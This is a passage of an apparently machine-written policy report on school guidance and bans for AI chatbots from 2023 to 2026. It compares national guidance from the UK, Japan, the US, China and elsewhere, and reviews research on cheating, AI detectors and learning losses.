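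The bans of 2026 are more careful than the first ones. New York's ban distinguishes between age groups, both cities' bans have an end date, and New York's pilots could produce some evidence if the city measures them properly. The new bans may also be harder to lift. The block that Banks reversed in 2023 had few organised defenders, but Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to almost any loosening now. Both districts have to decide on their longer-term policies before the next school year begins.

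## Non-binding AI guidance for schools since 2023

New York City left its schools without official AI guidance for nearly three years after it unblocked ChatGPT. Some national governments were much quicker. England's Department for Education published its position on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. Japan's education ministry issued provisional guidelines in July, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published advice to governments in September. All three texts were voluntary. Most national advice on pupils' use of AI is still voluntary, although some authorities have begun to make parts of theirs mandatory.

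### What the main texts ask of schools

Fengchun Miao and Wayne Holmes wrote UNESCO's *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) mainly for governments. They recommend a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in class, but note that many commentators would prefer 16. The choice of 13 seems to be based more on privacy law than on research on learning. American law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, and OpenAI had already set 13 as the minimum age for ChatGPT. UNESCO cannot make governments follow its advice, much of which is to pass binding rules, especially on pupils' data and the duties of AI companies.

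England has no national minimum age for pupils to use generative AI. The Department for Education's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), a policy paper revised four times by August 2025, covers general tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as well as products made for schools. The October 2023 version cited the government's "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI. Schools may decide whether pupils use generative AI. If they allow it, they should supervise pupils closely, respect the age limits in suppliers' terms and choose tools that filter and monitor what pupils see. A minister told parliament in April 2026 that schools should weigh the benefits and risks in their own setting before staff or pupils use generative AI, according to *Primary Education* (2026), a copy of the official record on the website Parallel Parliament.

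A second English text, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), sets safety standards for developers and suppliers of AI products, and suggests that schools "may also find them helpful" when choosing tools. The first version, from January 2025, called them expectations. According to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides on how the standards developed, the standards' headings include filtering, monitoring, security, privacy and intellectual property, and more than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions before the revision. The January 2026 version added cognitive development, which includes whether a chatbot might stop a child thinking, as well as emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation.

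The 2023 guidelines from Japan's education ministry neither required nor prohibited AI across the board. They suggested starting with limited trials in selected schools, urged particular care with primary pupils, and gave examples of good and bad uses. For example, a class might criticise a chatbot's answer to learn about its errors, but a pupil should not enter a chatbot's essay in a competition. In December 2024 the ministry replaced the guidelines with a second version, which was no longer labelled "provisional". It added checklists for teachers and local boards of education and more on how school staff could use AI in their own work. It still left the decision on pupils' use to schools and their boards.

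US federal law bars the education department from controlling what schools teach, so its guidance has always been cautious about lessons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Teaching and Learning* (2023), from the department's technology office, argued that teachers should stay in charge. It compared good classroom AI to an electric bicycle, whose rider still steers, rather than a robot vacuum cleaner. The Trump administration closed that office in 2025. In July that year, the department told states and districts in a letter that they could spend federal grants on AI for teaching materials, tutoring and careers advice if they obeyed privacy law and kept teachers in the lead. The education secretary, Linda McMahon, was still promoting AI in August 2026, when *Are kids “guinea pigs for chatbots”?* (Smith, 2026) pointed out that evidence of its effectiveness remained limited.

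States filled in some of the detail. Washington's guidance, for instance, asks pupils to start with their own question, then use AI, and finally check and rework the result themselves.

| Text | Minimum age | Pupils' use | Personal data | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2023 | 13 | Allowed with safeguards; governments should regulate | Governments should pass protective laws | Rethink what schools test and how |
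| England, policy paper | None; suppliers' limits apply | School decides; close supervision | Keep it out of generative AI tools | Exam boards' rules apply |
| Japan, 2023 and 2024 | None; suppliers' limits apply | School and local board decide; extra care in primary schools | Do not enter it | Passing off AI output as one's own is improper |
| US federal letter, 2025 | None | States and districts decide | Existing privacy law applies | States and districts decide |

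The texts agree on supervision, privacy and honest attribution, which few teachers would dispute. They are vaguest on what teachers most need to know, such as whether a 12-year-old may use a chatbot to plan an essay. UNESCO answers that question but cannot enforce its answer.

### What happens if a school ignores the advice

Ignoring any of these texts breaks no law, but a school can still get into trouble under rules that do not mention chatbots. An English teacher who pastes pupils' names and medical details into an unapproved tool may put the school in breach of data protection law. A pupil who submits AI-written coursework as original commits malpractice under the exam boards' rules and can lose the qualification. The statutory guidance on safeguarding children covers filtering and monitoring, and since 2025 it has also referred schools to the product safety standards.

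Officials sometimes use stronger words than the law supports. In January 2026 Olivia Bailey, a junior education minister, described the product standards as safeguards that developers "must meet", according to Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026). *Interacting with generative AI in education* (2025), the Department for Education's training material for school staff, tells them to "always follow" both the policy paper and the standards. But the standards offer schools only optional help. A head who reads all three could reasonably be unsure whether buying a product that fails the standards is forbidden or only discouraged.

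Inspection could settle the matter in practice, as it did for phones, but Ofsted has chosen not to use it that way. In 2025 it told schools that inspectors would not judge AI as a separate subject, though they could consider its effects on pupils. *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (Lucas, 2026) describes a September 2026 report that proposed a much stricter approach, in which Ofsted would mark schools down for weak AI strategies. This would make schools write strategies, but there is not yet much evidence that inspectors could use to tell good ones from bad.

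### How far the guidance reached teachers and pupils

In May 2023, UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities in its networks. Fewer than 10% had a policy or formal guidance on generative AI (about 7% of schools and 13% of universities). Institutions in these networks probably pay more attention to such issues than most, so the share among all institutions may have been lower. The survey came before UNESCO's guidance, so it can serve as a baseline but not as a test of that guidance.

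American surveys since then show school AI policies spreading more slowly than AI use. *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, combined surveys of pupils, parents, teachers, principals and district leaders. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked teachers similar questions for *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025).

| Measure, United States | Share | Survey |
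|---|---|---|
| Pupils who used AI for school, 2025 | 54% | RAND |
| Principals whose school or district had a policy or guidance on AI | 45% | RAND |
| Teachers reporting a policy on AI and academic integrity | 34% | RAND |
| Teachers who said their school had an AI policy | 19% | Gallup |
| Pupils whose teachers had not explicitly taught them to use AI for schoolwork | More than 80% | RAND |

Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 45% of principals and 19% of teachers. Part of it comes from the wording, since RAND counted guidance as well as policies, including guidance from districts. But some teachers probably work in schools that have a policy they have never seen. Surveys of phone rules found a similar gap between staff and pupils. For AI, principals and teachers differ even on whether rules exist, apart from whether pupils follow them.

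Training has grown faster. An earlier RAND study found that 48% of American districts had trained teachers in AI by autumn 2024, up from 23% a year before. The share was 67% among districts with the fewest poor pupils and 39% among those with the most. A district counts as having trained its teachers whether it offered one afternoon session or a year of coaching, and research on calculators suggests that the difference matters a great deal.

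England has less data. The former education secretary Damian Hinds told MPs in July 2025 that half of teachers in an official survey the previous November had used generative AI in their jobs, and about a quarter had no plans to (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The Department for Education relies on such surveys and on a larger study of school technology every two years, most recently published in November 2025 (Parallel Parliament's *Schools*). Ministers confirmed that the department does not publish comparisons of AI training in different types of school (Parallel Parliament's *Schools*, 2025), so it is impossible to tell whether England has a gap like the American one between richer and poorer districts.

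The charity the King's Trust surveyed 2,000 young people in Britain with the research company Public First, and its representative told MPs that 53% felt they had been left to work out AI on their own (Education Committee's *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education* (2026)). A report co-written by the former headteacher Sir Anthony Seldon found that fewer than one in ten young people believed the education system was preparing them for a world with AI (Tes' *AI-savvy students may not see school as ‘legitimate use’ of time* (2026)). Both surveys measured feelings, and a pupil could feel unprepared even after excellent lessons, since nobody knows what that world will look like. Still, the answers suggest that official guidance is not reaching pupils through their teachers.

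None of these figures shows that guidance changed what anyone does. Gallup's comparison of teachers who use AI every week comes closest. By their own estimates, AI saved these teachers nearly six hours a week, and the saving was 26% larger in schools with an AI policy. A policy may give teachers the confidence to use AI for more of their work, or well-organised schools may both write policies and save time in other ways. The time saved also does not show whether pupils learned more.

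International figures suggest that national guidance has limited influence on whether teachers use AI. In the OECD's 2024 survey of teachers, about three-quarters of those in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had used AI in their work in the past year, compared with fewer than a fifth in Japan and France. Japan had published national guidelines before most countries. Its ministry never required teachers to use AI, so low use does not breach the guidelines, but it shows that a country can have careful national guidance that few teachers have reason to consult.

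Singapore builds some of its advice into software. Its national learning platform has an AI assistant that works only when a teacher switches it on, and the teacher can cap how many exchanges a pupil has with it. Younger children learn mainly from print. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (2026), called these safeguards sensible but said they describe "intentions rather than outcomes". The education minister, Desmond Lee, had admitted in February that Singapore had no data of its own on whether AI erodes pupils' cognitive abilities, and said his ministry was studying the matter. But a platform that records when teachers switch the assistant on can at least show whether they follow the advice, which most ministries cannot check.

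### England in 2026

The House of Commons Education Committee opened an inquiry into AI and education technology in February 2026, covering education from nurseries to universities (Education Business' *New inquiry on technology’s role in education launched* (2026)). At its first hearing, in July, Kester Brewin, who had taught in secondary schools for 25 years, described returning in September to find new equipment in the room and no instructions. He worried that schools short of money would receive AI in the same way.

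On 8 September the Education Committee heard from researchers at University College London and Oxford, an official of the teachers' union NASUWT, exam boards and others (Education Committee, *The use of Artificial Intelligence and EdTech in Education*, 2026). *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (Jordan, 2026), published in Tes the next day, reported that MPs heard school leaders and teachers wanted "much clearer rules of the road" for teaching and learning. Witnesses criticised the department's guidance as "quite laissez-faire" and thought that "the jury is very much still out" on whether AI would reduce teachers' workload in the long run.

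This testimony came from people who work with schools, and nobody had measured how many heads felt desperate. But it fits the survey evidence, and it persuaded the committee's chair, Helen Hayes. Two weeks later, she said in a Tes interview, *Helen Hayes* (2026), that schools "urgently need" an AI framework.

In August the department had already awarded a £300,000 contract to a consultancy to write national standards on how teachers should use AI and other technology safely and effectively (Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026)). Such standards could give teachers the clarity they want, but only if they are specific, since a requirement to "use AI appropriately" would just repeat the policy paper.

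#### The code of practice and the certification scheme

In the autumn ministers concentrated on products instead. On 8 October *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'* (Kenney, 2026) reported that they were planning a certification scheme for education technology to help schools choose safe tools. It was unclear then whether companies would have to take part. On 3 November the education minister Paul Waugh announced that the government was working on a code of practice for such products. *Danger of edtech ‘Wild West’ for schools, warns minister* (Tes, 2026) reported that he was worried about platforms that use "gamification", or game-like rewards, to increase screen time.

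A week later the department published proposals covering AI tutoring tools, platforms for pupils with special educational needs, and school record systems (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). The department will run the certification itself. Taking part will be voluntary at first but may become a legal requirement if too few companies join (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026).

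The Dutch ministry used a similar threat with its phone agreement, and it should work at least as well on software companies. A company that wants to sell to English schools has a reason to join once its competitors have a certificate, and legislation would force it to join anyway. The usefulness of the certificates depends a good deal on what the department tests, since it is much easier to certify that a product stores data safely than that it helps a child learn. Ministers explained in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026) that a parallel programme tries out products in schools to measure their effect on workload and learning. Its results could in time make the certificates more useful.

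#### "AI chatbots should not be used in schools"

On 17 November, Tes published the story as *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026). Waugh was answering a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots" and concerns about "potential harm" in schools. He had probably spoken the day before, when MPs questioned education ministers in the Commons. Whittaker (2026) covered that session in *Live blog*.

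Taken literally, the remark contradicts the department's own advice. The policy paper discusses ChatGPT and Copilot by name and lets schools decide. The department had also updated its training materials in May. The last module, *Use cases of generative AI in education* (2025), shows staff how to choose AI tools and write prompts. Waugh may have meant that pupils should not use general-purpose chatbots. That reading fits the previous week's proposals, which were to certify AI tutoring tools rather than remove them.

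There is no sign that the department changed any text for schools to match the minister's words, so schools in England could still let pupils use chatbots in late November 2026. A head who saw only the headline might well have thought they couldn't, as readers of earlier headlines on calculators and Wikipedia might have been misled. This time, though, the minister seems to have supplied the strong wording himself.

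Ofqual, the exams regulator, had also hardened its tone. In October its head, Sir Ian Bauckham, warned against "undiscriminating" use of AI and called outsourcing pupils' thinking to it an "assault" on human potential, according to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026). He compared it to giving young people unlimited access to smartphones. His speech also changed no rules, but schools have reason to take Ofqual's views seriously because it has a say in how exam boards assess pupils.

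Britain's binding rules on chatbots apply to the companies that run them. Under the Online Safety Act, the companies behind some chatbots must protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content, and the government is using newer powers to extend the illegal-content duties to chatbots not previously covered (UK Parliament (2026)). Unlike school policies, these rules also apply when children are at home. But they only cover illegal and harmful content, so they don't stop a chatbot from writing a pupil's history essay.

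### Where advice is becoming a rule

Ohio's 2025 budget law required the state education department to write a model AI policy by the end of that year, and every public school district to adopt that model or its own policy by 1 July 2026. Tennessee imposed a similar requirement in 2024. Neither state tells districts what they must allow or forbid. An Ohio district can comply by adopting the state's model at a board meeting, so surveys of principals could show a policy in every district even if teachers haven't read it. The law does force each board to discuss the subject once, and it gives parents a document they can ask about. Its effect on lessons will depend on what districts do after adopting a policy.

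China has gone furthest in setting limits by age, with a guide that a committee under its education ministry published in May 2025. Under the guide, primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, although teachers can use it with them in class. Lower secondary pupils may explore how a system reaches its answers, and upper secondary pupils may use AI for research projects. Pupils of any age may not hand in AI-generated text as their own homework or exam answers, and teachers may not let AI replace them in their main work. The committee also advised local authorities to draw up lists of approved tools.

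These are mostly prohibitions, but the committee issued them as a guide, not a law. The distinction may matter less in a centralised system, where school heads have good reason to treat a ministry's advice as an instruction. New York's 2026 ban sets its main age limit at about 13 or 14, close to UNESCO's, while China sets its first at the end of primary school, at about 12. None of the three cites evidence that pupils above its age limit learn from chatbots while younger pupils do not.

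In November 2026, the United Arab Emirates' education ministry named 12 AI tools for classroom use, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Canva, the music generator Suno and Falcon, a language model developed in the country. *From ChatGPT to Canva* (Ata, 2026) reported that the list appears in a guide for parents, with suggestions such as composing a song about the periodic table or having a chatbot check a geography essay for language errors. The ministry recommends these tools, but Ata mentions no rule against using others, so the list is closer to advice than to the lists of approved software that New York is drawing up for its high school pilots.

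In February 2026 the Philippine education department issued its first comprehensive national text on AI in schools as a numbered order, though the title calls the contents "foundational guidelines". The department had recognised that AI had "outpaced" the existence of "enforceable policies". Sueno (2026) argued in *DepEd OKs classroom AI, now we must build the safety control* that the order deals with privacy breaches and misleading content but leaves teachers to manage AI's effect on how pupils come to know things. In January 2026 the government launched a programme to teach AI literacy to 1.5 million pupils, teachers and parents, which may do more for classrooms than the order's legal form.

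Northern Ireland's education department sent schools a circular on generative AI in May 2026, based on four principles that include digital safety and professional development. When an assembly member asked whether anyone had assessed the effect of AI on safeguarding in schools, the minister cited the circular and a planned pilot with up to 2,000 pupils (McGlone, 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in schools*). The circular is not an assessment of that effect, though the pilot may eventually produce one.

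### The case for keeping the guidance soft

The best argument for non-binding guidance is that the technology changes quickly. England added four subjects to its product standards within a year of publishing them, and a government can revise a web page in an afternoon. Officials who name a product in a rule, as the Emirates named "ChatGPT 5" in a parents' guide, will have to amend the rule each time the company releases a new version.

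Governments also have very little to base a rule on, even in a school system as well resourced as Singapore's. If a government made today's best guess compulsory, schools might still be following it years after researchers had shown it to be wrong, just as they went on teaching website checklists. South Korea's attempt to make AI textbooks compulsory led to lawsuits from publishers, a risk that publishing advice does not carry.

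Teachers also need room to use their judgement. The English training materials warn that what suits one setting may not suit another. Generative AI can run a speech tool that a disabled pupil depends on, a chatbot that translates for a new arrival or a chatbot that writes a book report. A single rule for all three would be either too loose or too harsh. New York wrote exceptions into its ban for this reason.

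### The case against

Officials can change non-binding guidance quickly, but they can also be slow to do so, as New York's were. The flexibility helps little if nobody revises the guidance for a year, because chatbots change a lot in that time.

Non-binding guidance also leaves the hardest decisions to school staff, who have little time to make them. A primary school with eight teachers cannot find out whether a tutoring program manipulates children's emotions or what happens to their data, but a government can require the company to show it. Leaving the choice to schools also helps those that already have expertise, which are more often in prosperous districts, according to RAND's figures. A school that restricts AI homework on its own has to explain to parents why nearby schools do not, and the Dutch schools that hesitated to ban phones alone faced a similar problem.

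Pupils also suffer when a school has no common rule. One teacher can encourage a pupil to plan an essay with a chatbot, and another can accuse the pupil of cheating for doing the same thing that afternoon. A one-page school rule would remove most of that unfairness. Whether the rule was strict or lenient would hardly matter, as long as it was the same in every classroom.

Most arguments for soft guidance concern teaching, and the strongest arguments against it concern products and fairness, so an authority can combine soft guidance with binding rules. It could make suppliers prove that their products are safe and still let teachers decide whether to use them. England seems to be moving that way with its certification scheme. A minimum age for children to use chatbots themselves is a harder case. It is simple to write, and schools can enforce it on their own devices, but no research shows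 whether the right age is 11, 13 or 16. UNESCO, China and New York have each picked an age anyway, while England and Japan have left the choice to each school.

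## How far the fears about chatbots have been borne out

Officials set age limits for chatbots to prevent particular harms. In 2023 they worried mainly that chatbots would do pupils' homework, weaken their skills, give them false information and collect their personal data. By 2026 they also feared that pupils would stop thinking for themselves and that children would depend emotionally on companion chatbots, which New York now bans for pupils of every age. Researchers have studied cheating and learning much more closely than the other concerns.

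### Cheating in surveys and homework records

Denise Pope and Victor Lee of Stanford University could compare cheating before and after ChatGPT because Pope had been surveying American high school pupils for more than a decade. In autumn 2023, 60 to 70% of pupils across 40 schools admitted to cheating, the same share as before, according to Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024). In an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Education, Lee said that AI was not making cheating more frequent, but that this might change as pupils got used to it.

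Later surveys have continued the comparison, including a similar one of 4,354 pupils in *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026). According to Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the large surveys find little or no change in self-reported dishonesty among high school pupils.

*60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) reports a Pew Research survey in which nearly 60% of teenagers said that pupils at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often", though they may have been repeating rumours. But 54% also said they used chatbots themselves for help with homework, twice the share a year earlier, and 10% relied on them for most or all of their schoolwork. School staff frequently tell Challenge Success (2026), the nonprofit that Pope co-founded, that they believe cheating has increased.

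Both kinds of survey could be right. The Stanford figure counts pupils who have cheated at all, so it would not change if a pupil who used to copy an occasional answer from a friend now had a chatbot write every essay.

Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, rather than self-reports. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. They compared word problems, which a pupil can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the pupil to manipulate a graph on screen. Before ChatGPT, the gap in the time pupils spent on the two types changed little. Over the next eleven quarters, high school pupils' time on word problems fell by 31.3% relative to graph problems. It fell by 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle school pupils, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds.

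A placement test for college students suggests that pupils have not simply become quicker at word problems. After ChatGPT's release, students sped up on word problems when they took the test unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. The records cannot show whether a particular pupil broke a rule, but they are much better evidence than surveys are that many older pupils now paste chatbot answers into their homework.

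### Coursework and detection software

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has reached a similar view of coursework. In *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (18 November 2026), the chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told exam boards that it was "increasingly difficult" to establish whether unsupervised extended writing was entirely a student's own. Ofqual will propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English. It based this on reports from teachers and exam boards rather than a count of affected essays. Teachers look for signs such as an unfamiliar style, a sudden improvement or an unexpectedly long essay, according to Bauckham's *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (2026), but a pupil who has worked hard could show all three.

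Many schools hoped that software would settle such cases. A detector estimates from patterns in a text how likely it is that a machine wrote it. It cannot prove this, and it becomes less accurate if a pupil rewrites the chatbot's sentences. The research blog beSpacific quoted a Daily Beast report that schools had bought many "unproven" detectors and that false accusations were rising.

Even an AI detector that wrongly flags only 1% of honest work could lead to up to 200 false accusations in a school where 1,000 pupils each hand in 20 pieces of work a year.

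Detectors have since improved. A 2025 evaluation of four found that one, Pangram, made almost no errors, even on text that students had disguised with other software. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment that used a later version of Pangram at Middlebury College, whose history department had barred students from citing Wikipedia in 2007. Pangram flagged 6.6% of the text by students who were forbidden to use AI and worked under supervision. Some of these students may have cheated, while others may write like a chatbot.

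Pangram also flagged 21.3% of the text by students who had mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things. Even when a detector correctly identifies some sentences as coming from a chatbot, it does not show whether the student broke a rule, particularly where each teacher sets a different one. Its score is a reason to ask a pupil about an essay, but not enough to justify punishment.

### Trials of learning with and without a chatbot

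A pupil who uses a chatbot may produce better work without learning anything. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a meta-analysis of 69 studies for confusing the two. The meta-analysis's main result, an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, was for "academic performance", which can include work done with the chatbot's help. Calculator studies had the same problem when they let pupils use calculators in the test.

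The best-known trial that separated performance from learning took place in a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in a scientific journal in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly divided nearly 1,000 pupils into three groups for mathematics revision sessions. All had their notes and textbook. One group also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, and another had a tutor version, designed with teachers' help, that gave hints rather than answers. The sessions covered about 15% of the year's mathematics curriculum. In each, pupils practised and then took a test without any help.

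| Group | Practice problems, compared with pupils without AI | Unaided test, compared with pupils without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor version | 127% better | About the same |

Pupils often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, and did not notice that they had learned less. The tutor version removed most of the harm but did not raise test scores above those of pupils without a chatbot, despite a large improvement in practice. Contractor and Reyes calculate that pupils with the tutor scored 0.18 SD higher on the test than those with the plain chatbot. That puts the plain chatbot's harm at roughly 0.2 SD, enough to move an average pupil down to about the 42nd percentile. The trial ran for one term, but pupils took the test in the same 90-minute session as the practice, so the trial did not measure how much they remembered later.

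In the Middlebury experiment, access to an ordinary chatbot improved test scores. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, mainly GPT-4o. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, that half scored 0.28 standard deviations (SD) higher than the others. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and when the researchers left out everyone who admitted doing so, the immediate gain fell to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

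How the students used ChatGPT mattered. Most asked it to explain the topic. The 9% who had it do the work submitted much better essays than students without AI, but had lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later. The students chose how to use it, so those who delegated the essay may have been less interested to begin with. Experiments that steer learners one way or the other avoid this problem. In four of six such experiments that Contractor and Reyes reviewed, learners steered towards hints, explanations or their own notes scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests.

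The estimated average gain across 14 other experiments is 0.19 SD, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. Results vary widely by subject and design. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers ten studies of programming courses, found a gain of 0.14 that could easily be due to chance. One of the larger gains, 0.31 SD, came from after-school English classes in Nigeria, where teachers guided pupils' sessions with Microsoft Copilot.

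Pupils left to use an AI tutor on their own may hardly use it. Sarah (2026), in *CAISE Notes — Issue #20*, a newsletter on children and AI, describes a two-year study of Khanmigo, the chatbot in the Khan Academy learning platform, among low-performing pupils at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The pupils opened the chatbot on only about a third of the days they used the platform, and many tried to get answers out of it or sent it off-topic messages. Their mathematics improved faster than a comparison group's, but the researchers did not credit the AI. In a second study in the same district, the chatbot appeared unprompted and pupils had to answer correctly before moving on. These pupils worked more slowly but did slightly better a week later without the chatbot.

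### Homework over several years

The trials were supervised, in classrooms or laboratories, whereas pupils doing homework choose their own chatbot and decide what to ask it. The largest study of such use, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), followed 26,811 pupils aged about 12 to 18 in one Chinese county for 30 months. It compared changes in the marks of pupils who had started using AI with changes among those who never did.

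After six months of AI use, homework marks had risen by 18% and the time spent on each assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Marks in monthly exams, which pupils sat without AI, had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam marks fell by 24% for high school and 18% for university, but the full drop took about two years to appear. A trial lasting a week or a term would miss most of this fall.

About 81% of the AI users finished homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they had probably copied it. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam results.

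The loss is hard to believe. The 20% fall in monthly exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, which would take an average pupil down to about the 8th percentile. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging marks over several subjects reduces the spread between pupils, and that the loss is about half as large by the usual measure. Even this smaller loss is more than three times the harm in the Turkish trial, though the Chinese pupils had used AI for much longer.

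The pupils also chose when to start using AI. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, notes that a shock such as a parent leaving to work elsewhere could both push a child towards AI and lower their marks. Strömberg and colleagues reply that pupils who did not use AI almost never lost 20%, so shocks cannot fully explain the losses. But by 2025 about 80% of pupils used AI, and a pupil who lost interest in school would probably have started using it to get through homework, and so would no longer be counted as a non-user. The direction of the result is credible, but its size needs confirming elsewhere.

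The American ALEKS records show a change in the same direction. Rismanchian and colleagues looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised college placement tests. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. At that rate, students who had previously got 60% right would now get about 53%. The plausible range for the fall is 2% to 44%, so the loss could be trivial or serious.

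PISA 2025 provides the broadest evidence but the weakest evidence about cause. Fifteen-year-olds who never or almost never had AI draft their written assignments scored 509 in science, while those who did so almost daily scored 481, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Family wealth does not explain the gap, because pupils who avoid AI tend to come from poorer homes. But struggling pupils may well use chatbots more, and the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* warns against reading the gap as an effect of AI. Pupils who used AI weekly "to help me learn" scored about the same as non-users.

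### What older models can still show

Most of these results come from models that companies have since replaced several times. The Turkish trial used GPT-4, the Middlebury experiment used GPT-4o, and the PISA pupils answered their questionnaires in 2025. As a partial solution, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that teachers run small, quick randomised trials of a tool while its makers are still developing it. The paper describes one such trial of a GCSE science tutor in English schools.

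Newer models should make better tutors, so the tutoring trials may underestimate what a good AI tutor could do today. Newer models also make copying more rewarding, because their answers are more often right. The harm in the Turkish trial came from pupils skipping the practice, and a more capable chatbot cannot replace that practice. Newer chatbots can also read a screenshot of a graph, so the comparison that Rismanchian and colleagues relied on will become less useful each year.

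In China, the exam penalty after five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025, even though the tools had improved. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that pupils or teachers were adapting. If so, the harm depends at least partly on habits, which schools can influence.

### False information, privacy and dependence

The fear that chatbots would mislead pupils was reasonable in 2023. Strömberg and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 correctly answered 72% of questions from China's university entrance exam and a leading Chinese chatbot 57%. Models have since become much more accurate, so this fear has weakened while the fear of copying has grown. Pupils still need to check information, and some use AI to do so. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 by the charity Internet Matters, 23% used AI to judge whether information was accurate. The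 children most often named TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook as sources of false information.

Exam results and classroom trials cannot show whether the fear about privacy is justified, because the harm comes from a leak or sale of data, possibly years later, and a pupil may never learn of it. Authorities can, however, inspect what a company does with data.

Emotional dependence is also hard to study through averages, because a trial of 1,000 pupils would not detect a harm that is severe but rare. Officials need not wait for such a trial before requiring safeguards. In September 2026, after the deaths of Adam Raine and others, California enacted Adam's Law, which places duties on chatbot companies. Surveys can count the teenagers who confide in chatbots, but they cannot easily show whether chatbots make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek them out. Researchers had the same difficulty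 with phones and social media.

Bauckham fears that chatbots will weaken pupils' independent thinking, which no exam fully measures. Pupils' unaided marks are the closest measure, and the Chinese results support him, especially as the losses were largest in subjects such as politics and geography. By contrast, PISA pupils who used AI almost daily reported more curiosity than other users. Both findings could reflect which pupils choose to use AI, and neither measures whether a pupil can form an argument alone.

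### Chatbots compared with earlier technologies

| Technology | What people feared | What researchers measured | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators | Pupils would forget arithmetic | No general loss in unaided calculation; a small loss at ages 9 to 10 | About ten years, from cheap calculators in the mid-1970s to the pooled results of 1986 |
| Wikipedia | Pupils would repeat its errors | Pupils judged websites badly in general; a few lessons helped | 12 years, from Middlebury's rule of 2007 to the 2019 experiment |
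| Phones | Distraction, bullying, poor mental health | Gains in grades after bans of zero to under 0.1 SD; mixed results on bullying and mental health | About ten years, from New York's first ban to the English study of 2015 |
| Chatbots: cheating | More pupils would cheat | No rise in self-reports; much less time on homework that pupils can paste | One year for surveys, three and a half for homework records |
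| Chatbots: lost skill | Pupils would learn less | Losses when pupils copy; no loss or gains when they get hints and explanations | 20 months for the Turkish trial, three and a half years for the Chinese study |
| Chatbots: false information and privacy | Pupils would believe errors and lose control of their data | Error rates of older models; no good measure of harm from lost privacy | Still open |
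| Chatbots: dependence | Children would rely on chatbots for company and for thinking | Surveys, individual cases and exam marks | Still open |

Researchers have worked much faster on chatbots than they did on calculators, and the fear that chatbots harm learning has so far proved better founded. Pupils who practised with a plain chatbot did worse when they no longer had it, which was not generally true of pupils who practised with calculators.

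Even so, chatbots and calculators are alike in an important way, because teaching can decide how either one affects learning. Children in the Calculator Aware Number project explored numbers with a calculator and still learned mental arithmetic, and students who ask a chatbot for explanations can likewise still learn the topic. With both tools, assisted work is a poor guide to what a pupil knows, and caution matters most with young children who are still learning the basics.

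The comparison with calculators is limited because a chatbot can take on more of the task. A calculator does the sum after the pupil has read the problem, chosen the method and entered the numbers. A chatbot can do all of that and write the explanation, in every subject. Most calculator studies also examined lessons with a teacher present, so they are more comparable to the supervised classes in Nigeria than to homework in China. Unlike calculators, chatbots can also change after schools adopt them, collect children's data and act as companions.

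## When non-binding guidance changed practice and when it did not

How pupils use a chatbot seems to matter more than whether they have one, so AI guidance is useful only if it changes what people do. Earlier guidance on classroom technology sometimes changed practice but often did not. The table shows the instrument officials chose in each case and the lever, if any, behind it. "Not measured" means nobody appears to have published a usable figure on what teachers or pupils did.

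| Case | Instrument | Lever | Measured change in practice | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
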